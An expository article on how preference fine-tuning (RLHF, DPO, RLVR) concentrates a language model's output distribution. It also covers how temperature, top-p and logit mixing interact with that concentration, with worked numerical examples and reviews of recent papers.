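# How preference fine-tuning changes what sampling temperature and decoding settings do

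## How a language model's output is sampled, and what preference fine-tuning adds

A large language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. A second procedure, the decoder, uses those probabilities to choose the words. Users and developers control the decoder with a few numbers, the best known of which are temperature and top-p. Most of these people work with models that have gone through preference fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that people, or another model used as a judge, rate more highly. This training changes the probabilities, so the same temperature or top-p can have quite different effects before and after it.

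### From scores to a choice of token

The decoder chooses one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary; Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, put the vocabulary of Meta's model family of that name at 32,000 tokens. For a given text so far, the model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

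p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. The decoder selects a token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the next position. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

Four tokens are enough to show what the settings do. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, uses the raw scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Here we assign them to "mat", "sofa", "floor" and "moon" as possible next words after "The cat sat on the". At T = 1, the exponentials of the scores are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 19.13, so "mat" has a probability of 12.18 / 19.13, or 63.7%.

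| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat (2.5) | 86.9% | 63.7% | 51.8% |
| sofa (1.35) | 8.7% | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| floor (1.0) | 4.3% | 14.2% | 19.1% |
| moon (−1.0) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| Greedy decoding keeps | mat | mat | mat |
| Top-k with k = 2 keeps | mat, sofa | mat, sofa | mat, sofa |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps | mat, sofa | mat, sofa, floor | mat, sofa, floor |
| Entropy before any cut (nats) | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.15 |

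Temperature changes the ratios between token probabilities but not the order of the tokens. The ratio of two probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so "mat" is about 3.2 times as probable as "sofa" at T = 1, 10 times at T = 0.5 and 2.2 times at T = 1.5. Raising every T = 1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling gives the same result. The effect of a given temperature therefore depends on the gaps between logits that training has produced. If the top token's logit is 10 higher than the next token's, the top token is about 22,000 times as probable at T = 1 and still nearly 800 times as probable at T = 1.5.

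Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It is the limit of the formula as T approaches zero, but at exactly zero the formula would divide by zero. *The Token Not Taken* notes that software usually handles a temperature of 0 as a special case and decodes greedily or nearly so.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2 and T = 1, "mat" and "sofa" have probabilities of 76% and 24% after rescaling.

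Top-p, or nucleus, sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for p. At T = 1, "mat" and "sofa" add up to 83.9%, so top-p also keeps "floor", which brings the total to 98.1%. After rescaling, the three have probabilities of 64.9%, 20.6% and 14.5%. At T = 0.5, "mat" and "sofa" already add up to 95.6%, so top-p excludes "floor".

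In these figures, temperature is applied before the cut, so a high temperature can keep the cut from removing unlikely tokens. At T = 3, "moon" would have a probability of 12%, and a top-p of 0.9 would keep all four tokens. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) describes the same effect in full vocabularies, where a high temperature can flatten the distribution so much that top-p lets in very improbable tokens and the text loses coherence. Min-p sampling is one response, and it sets the cut-off as a fraction of the most likely token's probability.

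The last row of the table gives the entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and, for four tokens, reaches its maximum of ln 4 = 1.39 when all are equally likely. The unit is the nat, used with natural logarithms. The exponential of entropy is easier to interpret. At T = 1 it is e^0.96, or about 2.6, so the distribution is as uncertain as a fair draw among 2.6 tokens. The branching factor, which comes up later, is this quantity averaged over a response. Cutting tokens also lowers entropy. The top-p cut at T = 1 lowers it from 0.96 to 0.89, and Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compute entropy from the distribution after the cut. A model's entropy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the decoder settings used.

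### Why base models needed the cut

Top-p dates from a time when researchers mostly sampled from base models, which have been pre-trained on text but not yet trained to act as assistants. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) after finding that both obvious ways of decoding such a model failed. They had GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter OpenAI model, continue the openings of web documents, and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoders.

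With greedy decoding, 73.66% of passages ended in a repeated phrase, compared with 0.28% of human texts. Each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one. Human writing regularly moves to words to which the model assigns lower probability. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious. If they are right, a better model of the same kind would still not make the most probable text good.

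Pure sampling, which draws from the full distribution at T = 1, rarely looped but drifted into incoherence. One sample invented an animal called the "umidauda". Perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a text higher probability, was 12.38 for human text, 22.73 for pure samples and 1.50 for greedy text.

Holtzman and colleagues blamed what they called the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability but together have too much. The problem gets worse as the text gets longer. If, for illustration, bad tokens held 1% of the probability at every step, a 200-token passage would have about a 13% chance of avoiding them all. Each bad token that is sampled also becomes part of the context for everything after it.

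Lowering the temperature shrinks the tail but also sharpens the choice among good tokens, which brings repetition back. With top-k, a small fixed k discards good tokens when many continuations are reasonable, while a large one lets bad tokens in when only one or two are, and rescaling makes those bad tokens more likely. Top-p adapts the number of tokens it keeps to the shape of the distribution. At p = 0.95 it gave a perplexity of 13.13, close to the human figure, with 0.36% of passages looping. On a combined score for quality and diversity it reached 0.97, against 0.67 for pure sampling. Its lead over top-k was small when k was large, with k = 640 scoring 0.94. The metric gives nearly zero to any decoder that rules tokens out, so the researchers mixed a little of the uncut distribution back in to score both truncation methods.

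Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical account of truncation in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They proved that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that each sampled token has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it really could occur at that point. On this view, truncation corrects for errors in the model's estimated probabilities. The account does not show how to choose a temperature, and the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) still describes that choice as a matter of ad hoc experiment for each application.

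### The training stages

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. At each position in a text, training adjusts the model to reduce −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Meta trained Llama 2 this way on 2 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent pipeline from the Allen Institute for AI, in which pre-training has three parts: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, and 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the model to long documents. The midtraining data deliberately includes instructions and worked reasoning, so a recent "base model" may already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

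Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to a small set of example prompts and responses. Touvron and colleagues stopped collecting after 27,540 examples and computed the loss only on the response tokens.

Preference fine-tuning follows, and here the training signal changes. SFT corrects the model token by token towards one given response, whereas preference methods compare whole responses and push the model away from the worse ones as well as towards the better, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. The classic method is the one in the title of that book, RLHF for short. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. From the rankings the team fitted a reward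 model r, a network that gives a response y to a prompt x a single score, such that

probability that people prefer y_w to y_l = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any difference in score to a number between 0 and 1. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model, π, to raise the average over its own sampled responses of

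r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π_ref is the reference model, the SFT model from which this stage starts. The second term averages to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Touvron and colleagues used β = 0.01 for their smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. They found that the penalty kept training stable and made it harder for the model to earn high scores with responses that people dislike.

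Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), it also takes less compute because it generates no new responses during training.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced as a final step after SFT and preference tuning. A program supplies the reward instead of a model of human preferences. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes DeepSeek's reasoning model, the program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests, and whether the output has the required format. For each question, the trainers sample 16 responses and reinforce those that score above the group's average.

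Developers don't always follow this conventional order. Olmo 3's reasoning models go through SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn, but the same team also trained versions with RLVR directly on the base model. DeepSeek did the same with R1-Zero, and alternated rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning for R1. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers now often skip preference tuning entirely in reasoning and agent work with checkable rewards. These variations make "base" and "tuned" models harder to compare, because the difference between them may come from several stages.

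### An estimate of text and a trained policy

Lambert gives two large models the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and both correctly name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B, a base model, then continues the text much as a scraped web page might, with the governor of Florida, a Senate career and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, responds as if it had been asked a question, adding only the dates of Bush's two terms before it stops.

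This is because pre-training and preference fine-tuning optimize the model's probabilities for different goals. Suppose that in the training text 60% of writers follow a prompt with answer A and 40% with answer B. If the model gives A the probability q, its average pre-training loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q matches the frequency of A, 0.6. Now suppose that a reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.9. The expected reward is 0.9 + 0.1q, which is highest at q = 1, so maximizing reward means never giving B, even though A scores only slightly higher. The KL penalty keeps q below 1, by an amount that an exact formula in the next section describes, but q no longer estimates how often people write A.

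Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, call the two kinds of system world models, which predict what text comes next, and agent models, which act towards a goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent model's distribution is called a policy, a rule for choosing actions. By this distinction, a language model becomes an agent model in the training that follows SFT, because SFT still fits the frequencies of a body of text, though a small and carefully written one. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because the KL penalty ties the policy to the earlier estimate, and Ouyang and colleagues also mixed updates on ordinary pre-training text into the training of the final version of InstructGPT.

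Sampling a base model at T = 1 follows the model's own estimate of how people write, including its errors in the tail. Lower temperatures and top-p cuts depart from that estimate to limit those errors. Sampling a tuned model at T = 1 reproduces the policy as training left it. A different temperature gives a different policy, which nobody has trained or scored unless training sampled at that temperature. The temperature used in training varies between pipelines, and even within one. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled the responses to be rewarded at temperature 1, then lowered it to 0.7 in the second round because higher values made the text incoherent.

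## Why preference fine-tuning concentrates probability

A short derivation gives the exact probability that the KL penalty leaves for responses other than the highest-scoring one. Most explanations of why tuned models give a narrower range of answers start from this result.

### The optimum of reward minus the KL penalty

For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the distribution π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

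Now define another distribution, which multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible responses, so the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

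Training can change only the KL term, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore π*, the reference distribution reweighted to favour higher-reward responses. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO has the same optimum when the logistic preference model holds.

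In the earlier example, answer A had a reference probability of 0.6 and scored 0.1 higher than answer B. The tilt multiplies A's odds by exp(0.1/β), which raises its probability to 80% at β = 0.1 and to 99.997% at β = 0.01, the value used for the smaller Llama 2 models.

With three answers and β = 0.25, the calculation looks like this:

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
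| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| exp(r/β) | 54.6 | 7.39 | 1 |
| Product | 27.3 | 2.22 | 0.2 |
| Optimum π* | 0.919 | 0.075 | 0.007 |

Entropy falls from 1.03 nats to 0.31, or from an effective 2.8 answers to 1.4.

The formula doesn't always imply sharpening. If the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the second response's reward is 0.55 higher, the optimum at β = 0.25 is an even split, which has more entropy than the reference. Concentration requires reward gaps that are large relative to β, rewards that favour responses that were already likely, or training that departs from the optimum. The proposed causes below differ mainly in which of these conditions they involve.

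*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every response with a nonzero reference probability keeps a nonzero probability. This guarantee is weak, because at β = 0.025 the third answer would keep a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ and, in practice, sampling would never produce it.

### Why raising the temperature does not restore the reference model

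Sampling the optimum at temperature T gives probabilities proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1/T) · exp(r(y) / (βT))

Sampling at a temperature T above 1 gives the same exponential factor as training with a larger penalty, βT. But it also raises the reference probabilities to the power 1/T, which flattens differences that the reference model had before preference training.

In the three-answer example, restoring the original ratio between the first and second answers takes T ≈ 4.9, while restoring the ratio between the first and third takes T ≈ 5.4, so no single temperature does both. The mismatch is small here because the rewards happen to rank the answers in the same order as the reference model. If the rewards were 0, 0.5 and 1 instead, the optimal probabilities would be 0.037, 0.163 and 0.801, and no temperature could recover the reference distribution, because temperature never changes the order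 of the answers.

Combining the logits of the two models works differently. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, give the tuned model's logits a weight λ and the reference model's a weight 1 − λ. The resulting probabilities are proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1−λ) · π*(y)^λ ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(λ r(y) / β)

This is the optimum for a penalty of β/λ, with the reference probabilities unchanged. An equal mixture (λ = 1/2) has the same effect as doubling β, and λ = 0 gives the reference model.

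| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Tuned model, T = 1 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Tuned model, T = 2 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Tuned model, T = 5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Tuned model, T = 10 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Half-and-half logit mixture, T = 1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The equivalence is exact only for whole responses and a model that has reached its optimum. A decoder has to mix one token at a time, because nobody can compute Z over every possible response. Liu and colleagues tested this token-by-token approximation on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a model at β = 0.1, mixed its logits with λ between 0.5 and 10, and also retrained models at the corresponding penalties. They then used Google's PaLM 2 to compare the summaries for 1,000 posts. The mixed and retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ above 1, where mixing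 extrapolates beyond the tuned model. But with the 7-billion-parameter chat model Zephyr, λ = 10 produced partly garbled text.

Mixing also needs access to both models and roughly doubles decoding time and memory. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids the extra time and memory by training a single model to reproduce the mixed distribution.

### Token-level and whole-response temperature

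The formula for π* adjusts the probabilities of whole responses, but a decoder applies temperature to each token separately. These two adjustments can move probability in opposite directions.

Suppose a response can begin with token a, with probability 0.4, or token b, with probability 0.6. Token a has only one possible continuation, while b has ten, all equally likely. The response that begins with a then has a probability of 0.4, and each of the ten that begin with b has a probability of 0.06.

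| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level: the a response | 31% | 40% | 45% |
| Token-level: each b response | 6.9% | 6.0% | 5.5% |
| Whole-response: the a response | 82% | 40% | 21% |
| Whole-response: each b response | 1.8% | 6.0% | 7.9% |

Lowering token-level temperature favours b, because it acts on the first-token probabilities of 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b, whereas lowering whole-response temperature favours a, because it acts on the response probabilities of 0.4 and 0.06. Greedy decoding picks b first and produces a response with a probability of 0.06, although the response starting with a is nearly seven times as likely.

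*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that whole-response temperature always preserves the ranking of responses, but token-level temperature can change it. In the example, each b response becomes more likely than the a response when the token-level temperature is below T ≈ 0.18. So even if preference fine-tuning only lowered the reference model's whole-response temperature, the token-level temperature setting in an ordinary decoder would not exactly reverse the change.

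Raising the sampling temperature (T) can damage the text. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained version of Mistral-7B-Instruct for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. At T = 1, the model often named the doctor Amelia. At T = 1.4, the stories varied more, but some broke down into strings of non-words.

### Raters' liking for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, look for the cause of narrowing in the preference data. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things that are familiar and easy to process. If raters do this too, they will reward a response partly for being typical. The paper represents typicality by the reference model's own log-probability:

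r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the response's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y) / β)

Among equally good responses, the tuned model's distribution is the reference distribution raised to a power above 1. This has the same effect as lowering the reference model's temperature over whole responses. A request for a joke about coffee has many acceptable answers, so raters' slight preference for familiar text can determine which ones the model favors.

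*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. The paper compares 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, checking whether the more typical response also got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α is 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised a response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

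These values can't go directly into the exponent because the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs the total for the response. If every response had 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 for the average would correspond to 0.00285 for the total. The exponent would then be 1.03 rather than 6.7 at β = 0.1, and 1.29 rather than 58 at β = 0.01. The data are much better evidence that the bias exists than that it is large enough to cause mode collapse.

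Matching pairs on correctness also leaves other differences in quality. Clear, well-organized text may be both more helpful and more probable under a base model. A second test in the paper doesn't control for quality at all, so the problem is greater there. In that test, the preferred response had the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs across five base models and four preference datasets. GPT-4 chose the preferred responses in one of those datasets, so the pattern is not confined to human raters.

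The paper's remedy, asking a model for several responses with their probabilities, increases variety. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it no better overall than simply asking for all the answers, so the remedy's success is not evidence for this theory in particular.

### Majority preferences and small values of β

A second explanation needs no bias in the raters, only disagreement between them. Suppose a share p of raters prefers the first of two responses. A reward model that fits these preferences exactly will score the first response higher by ln(p/(1 − p)). Tilting the reference distribution then multiplies the odds of the first response by

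(p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the odds among raters to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability and β is 0.1, an 80–20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the fine-tuned model, and a 60–40 split becomes 98% to 2%. The model would reproduce the raters' proportions only at β = 1.

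Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to choices that hardly matter, such as which of two synonyms to use, and expect the tuned model to pick the same one nearly every time. Whether it does depends on β. A 52–48 split becomes 99.97% at β = 0.01 but only 69% at β = 0.1, and an exactly even split doesn't change.

They name the KL penalty as the cause, which can sound as if removing it would help. In fact removing it would make the concentration worse. The penalty has two parts:

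−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ_y π(y) ln π_ref(y)

The KL penalty has two parts, one that rewards entropy and one that rewards responses to which the reference model assigns high probability. Because β multiplies both, lowering it to let the model move away from the reference also weakens the reward for entropy. Slocum and colleagues trained models with a separate, larger weight on entropy. The responses were more varied, and quality fell less than it did when they raised the token-level temperature.

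Amplifying majority preferences somewhat may be useful. In the HH-RLHF preference dataset, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be noise. Where it is, following the majority reduces the effect of individual errors, as taking a vote does.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make the argument more general by dropping any assumption about where the rewards come from. For any two responses,

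π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 between two responses multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000. Training then effectively targets a single response, and a better optimizer would only reach it more reliably.

When two answers earn equal rewards, as is common in RLVR, the exponential equals 1, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 50%, another correct answer 1%, and wrong answers the remaining 49%. Training that only removes the wrong answers leaves the two correct ones at about 98% and 2%. The first answer dominates because it was already 50 times as likely as the second in the reference model.

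Researchers disagree about whether a different penalty would help. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of diversity loss in RLVR have overlooked the choice of divergence, and they propose alternatives to the usual reverse KL penalty. One candidate is forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the tuned model's and has a reputation for covering all the modes of a distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues found that, as a penalty in reinforcement learning, forward KL has a different optimum that need not cover all the modes. They propose changing the rewards instead of the penalty.

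### Pressure from expected reward during training

All of this concerns the end point of training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the path. They consider a model that chooses among a short list of outcomes and follows the gradient of its expected reward, with no KL penalty in the equation. The log-ratio of two outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

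p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the likelier one gets the larger update. This increases its lead, which makes the next update larger still.

The researchers say that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal, but their equation supports this only if some worse outcome is also present. When every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero, so the probabilities don't change.

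When a worse answer is possible, training favors the more likely of two equally rewarded answers. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 20% and a wrong one has 50%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the equation gives about 82% and 17% for the correct ones. Their ratio has grown from 1.5 to 4.8, whereas the KL-regularized optimum would have kept it at 1.5. The drift slows as the wrong answer disappears, because the advantages of both correct answers shrink towards zero.

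Sinha and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism on a grid with two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the group-average method also used to train DeepSeek-R1. The policy reached both end points early in training, but eventually nearly 100% of samples went to the one with more paths. An entropy bonus did not prevent this.

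A KL penalty may be enough to keep a model's probability spread over several equally correct answers. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) ran GRPO on a problem with 100 possible actions and two separate groups of rewarded ones. The trained model kept both groups whenever β, the weight of the KL penalty, was above zero. They conclude that when ordinary reinforcement learning sharpens the distribution over equally correct answers, the cause is the optimization process rather than the optimum of the objective. They also note that developers don't always use an explicit KL penalty and rarely train models to convergence, so a real model may remain far from the optimal distribution.

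Experiments on language models are harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues also trained a language model using GRPO with a KL penalty on puzzles with many valid answers. On causal-inference puzzles, its samples included only 16% of the valid answers, compared with 44% when they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group of samples. This fits their theory, but the 16% could also be low because the reference model already strongly favoured a few valid answers.

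### Two causes specific to DPO

DPO can concentrate probability far more than its nominal β suggests. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, its loss is

−ln σ(β [ln(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l))])

The loss keeps falling as the bracketed term grows, so no finite value of that term minimises it. If the data always favour y_w over y_l, the best fit gives y_l a probability of zero, however large β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic.

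Small samples make preferences look more deterministic than they are. If 80% of people would choose y_w, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and a single rater always gives a unanimous result. RLHF is less affected because its reward model usually underfits such data and assigns a finite reward gap, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy near the reference model. Stopping DPO early also limits how much probability concentrates.

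The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall even when both become less likely. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) shows that the gradient lowers the rejected response's probability faster than it raises the preferred one's. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked a range of responses during DPO and found that none of them gained probability, not even the preferred ones.

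Their answer is a property of the softmax function that they call the squeezing effect. A gradient step that makes one output less likely lowers that output's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that output's current probability. The most likely output therefore gets the biggest increase. Here is one large step (size 1) against an output that starts at 5%:

| | Top output | Second | Third | Rejected |
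|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| After | 70.8% | 20.8% | 7.2% | 1.3% |

The top output gained almost 11 percentage points of probability, but the rejected output lost less than 4, so most of the gain came from outputs that the training step had not targeted.

Ren and Sutherland prove for a simple classifier that the rejected output always loses probability and that the most likely of the other outputs always gains it. In their account, this squeezing tends to be stronger when the distribution is already peaked and when the rejected output was already unlikely. Both conditions are common in off-policy DPO, where the responses come from people or other models. Language models are more complicated because each step also pushes the preferred response up, and a change at one token affects others. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct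 Preference Optimization*, a later paper, also attributes the effect to the updates that push the rejected response down.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

| Proposed cause | Which responses gain | What should reduce the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias | Those the reference model already found likely | Raters or rewards that ignore familiarity; a larger β |
| Majority amplification | Those most raters prefer, even if previously rare | A larger β |
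| Small β in general | Those with the highest reward, even by a tiny margin | A larger β, but only where rewards differ |
| Expected-reward dynamics | Whichever good response is ahead during training | A KL penalty, if training gets close to its optimum |
| DPO's weak regularization | The preferred response in each pair, relative to the rejected one | More raters per pair or earlier stopping; hardly a larger β |
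| DPO's squeezing effect | The model's top response, even if no rater saw it | Rejected responses that the model itself was likely to produce |

One informative test would use prompts for which most raters prefer a response that the reference model rarely gives. Majority amplification predicts that this response will come to dominate the model's outputs. Typicality bias would make that less likely, and squeezing would favour the response the model was already most likely to give.

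RLVR offers another test, because its reward comes from a program that checks answers and does not depend on raters' taste for familiar wording or on majority opinion. The optimum also preserves the ratios among the probabilities of correct answers. If those ratios become more extreme during RLVR, the expected-reward dynamics are a better explanation than anything in the preference data. A fall in total entropy would not be enough evidence, since removing wrong answers can also lower it.

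A decoder could also reverse the effects of some causes more fully than others. When typicality bias narrows the distribution among equally good responses, the correction is a higher temperature over whole responses, which the usual token-level setting only approximates. When differences in reward caused the narrowing, mixing in the reference model's logits reduces the tilt towards high-reward responses without flattening the reference distribution. After squeezing, mixing still moves the output towards the reference model, but the result no longer matches what training with a larger β would produce.

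## How much the distribution narrows, and at which training stage

Researchers can use the formula for the optimum to predict how much a model's output distribution narrows only if they know its rewards, its β and how close training came to the optimum. Outsiders seldom know all three, so they sample from a base model and its tuned version and compare how varied the outputs are.

### The branching factor

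Yang and colleagues express that spread as a branching factor, B. Let H be the entropy of a model's distribution over whole responses to a prompt, and N the length of a response in tokens. Then exp(H) is the effective number of responses. A tree that splits into B branches at each of N steps has B^N end points, and setting the two numbers equal gives

B = exp(H / N)

Modest differences in B compound because B applies at every token. Over 50 tokens, a B of 1.2 corresponds to about 9,100 effective responses, and a B of 2.4 to about 10^19.

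Nobody can list every possible response, so Yang and colleagues estimated H from 50 samples per prompt, drawn at T = 1 with a top-p of 0.9. They computed the entropy of the next-token distribution after the top-p cut at each position in a sample. They averaged these entropies over the response and then over the 50 samples, and took the exponential. The method relies on the chain rule for entropy, under which the expected sum of the next-token entropies along a response is H.

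Computing the full distribution at every position of a long response takes too much memory, so Yang and colleagues substituted −ln p, where p is the probability of the sampled token. Whatever text came before, the average of −ln p over the possible tokens equals the entropy at that position, so the substitute's errors average zero and are uncorrelated across positions. The variance of their sum therefore grows no faster than N, the number of tokens, and the variance of the per-token average shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. The researchers recommend exact entropies up to a length of 20 to 50 tokens and the substitute beyond that.

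Absolute values of B are probably too low because small samples miss rare continuations. The estimates kept rising as the researchers went from 4 samples to 64. B also depends on the tokenizer, since one that cuts text into more pieces spreads the same H over a larger N, so B is mainly useful for comparing models within a family. B also doesn't show where in a response the choices occur. A two-token response has a B of 2 whether it has two equally likely options at each position or four at the first and one at the second.

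The main comparison covered base and tuned Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks were exam questions, news articles, stories, writing that had to avoid certain words, and continuing a string of random tokens. Tuning typically reduced B by a factor of 2 to 5. At the first positions of a response, B often fell close to tenfold, from about 12 to 1.2. On every task, tuning affected B more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

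The measured gap can be much smaller under other settings. On science and mathematics questions at T = 0.6, B was 1.31 for the base Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the tuned version. The lower temperature narrows both models' distributions, and each prompt contained five worked examples, which probably showed the base model what form an answer should take.

### The decline along a response

B also tends to fall over the course of a response. This happens in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt is a random string, so neither tuning nor the meaning of the text can fully explain it. Yang and colleagues propose that a model becomes more predictable as it conditions on its own output.

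To test this, they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones and let the model continue. In both base and tuned models, B jumped at the replacement and then generally fell again. B stayed in a lower range in the tuned models and fell faster. In a related test, they gave models a task, a partial plan and a message about what had just happened. B was higher when the message disrupted the plan, such as a cart blocking a warehouse robot's corridor, than when it reported normal progress. This increase was smallest in the most heavily tuned models.

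These experiments separate the decline from the effect of tuning. They are weaker evidence that the model's *own* output causes the decline, because random tokens differ from that output in coherence as well as origin. A coherent human-written passage would be a better control. If B stayed low after one, coherent context would be the cause, regardless of who wrote it.

Yang and colleagues argue that a narrowed model is locked into one path. They cut off an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model's responses at the 25th or 200th token, sampled new endings and found that accuracy dropped sharply. But if a model produces both the prefix and the new ending at the same settings, the combined response has the same distribution as an uninterrupted one, so average accuracy should not change. The drop suggests that the settings, the length limit or the choice of prefixes differed, which makes it poor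 evidence for their claim.

### Giving a base model a tuned-style opening

Tuning has its largest effect on the first few tokens, and tuned models often start with a stock word such as "Sure". Yang and colleagues hypothesize that such words lead into predictable continuations already present in the base model, so tuning mostly steers the model toward these continuations rather than creating them.

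They tested the idea with nudging, in which the base Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response and the tuned Llama-3-8B supplied one word whenever the base model's top token had a low probability. B fell quickly on a set of general instructions and more slowly on exam questions, and most of the nudges came early. The tuned model was the smaller of the two, so superior knowledge is unlikely to explain the drop.

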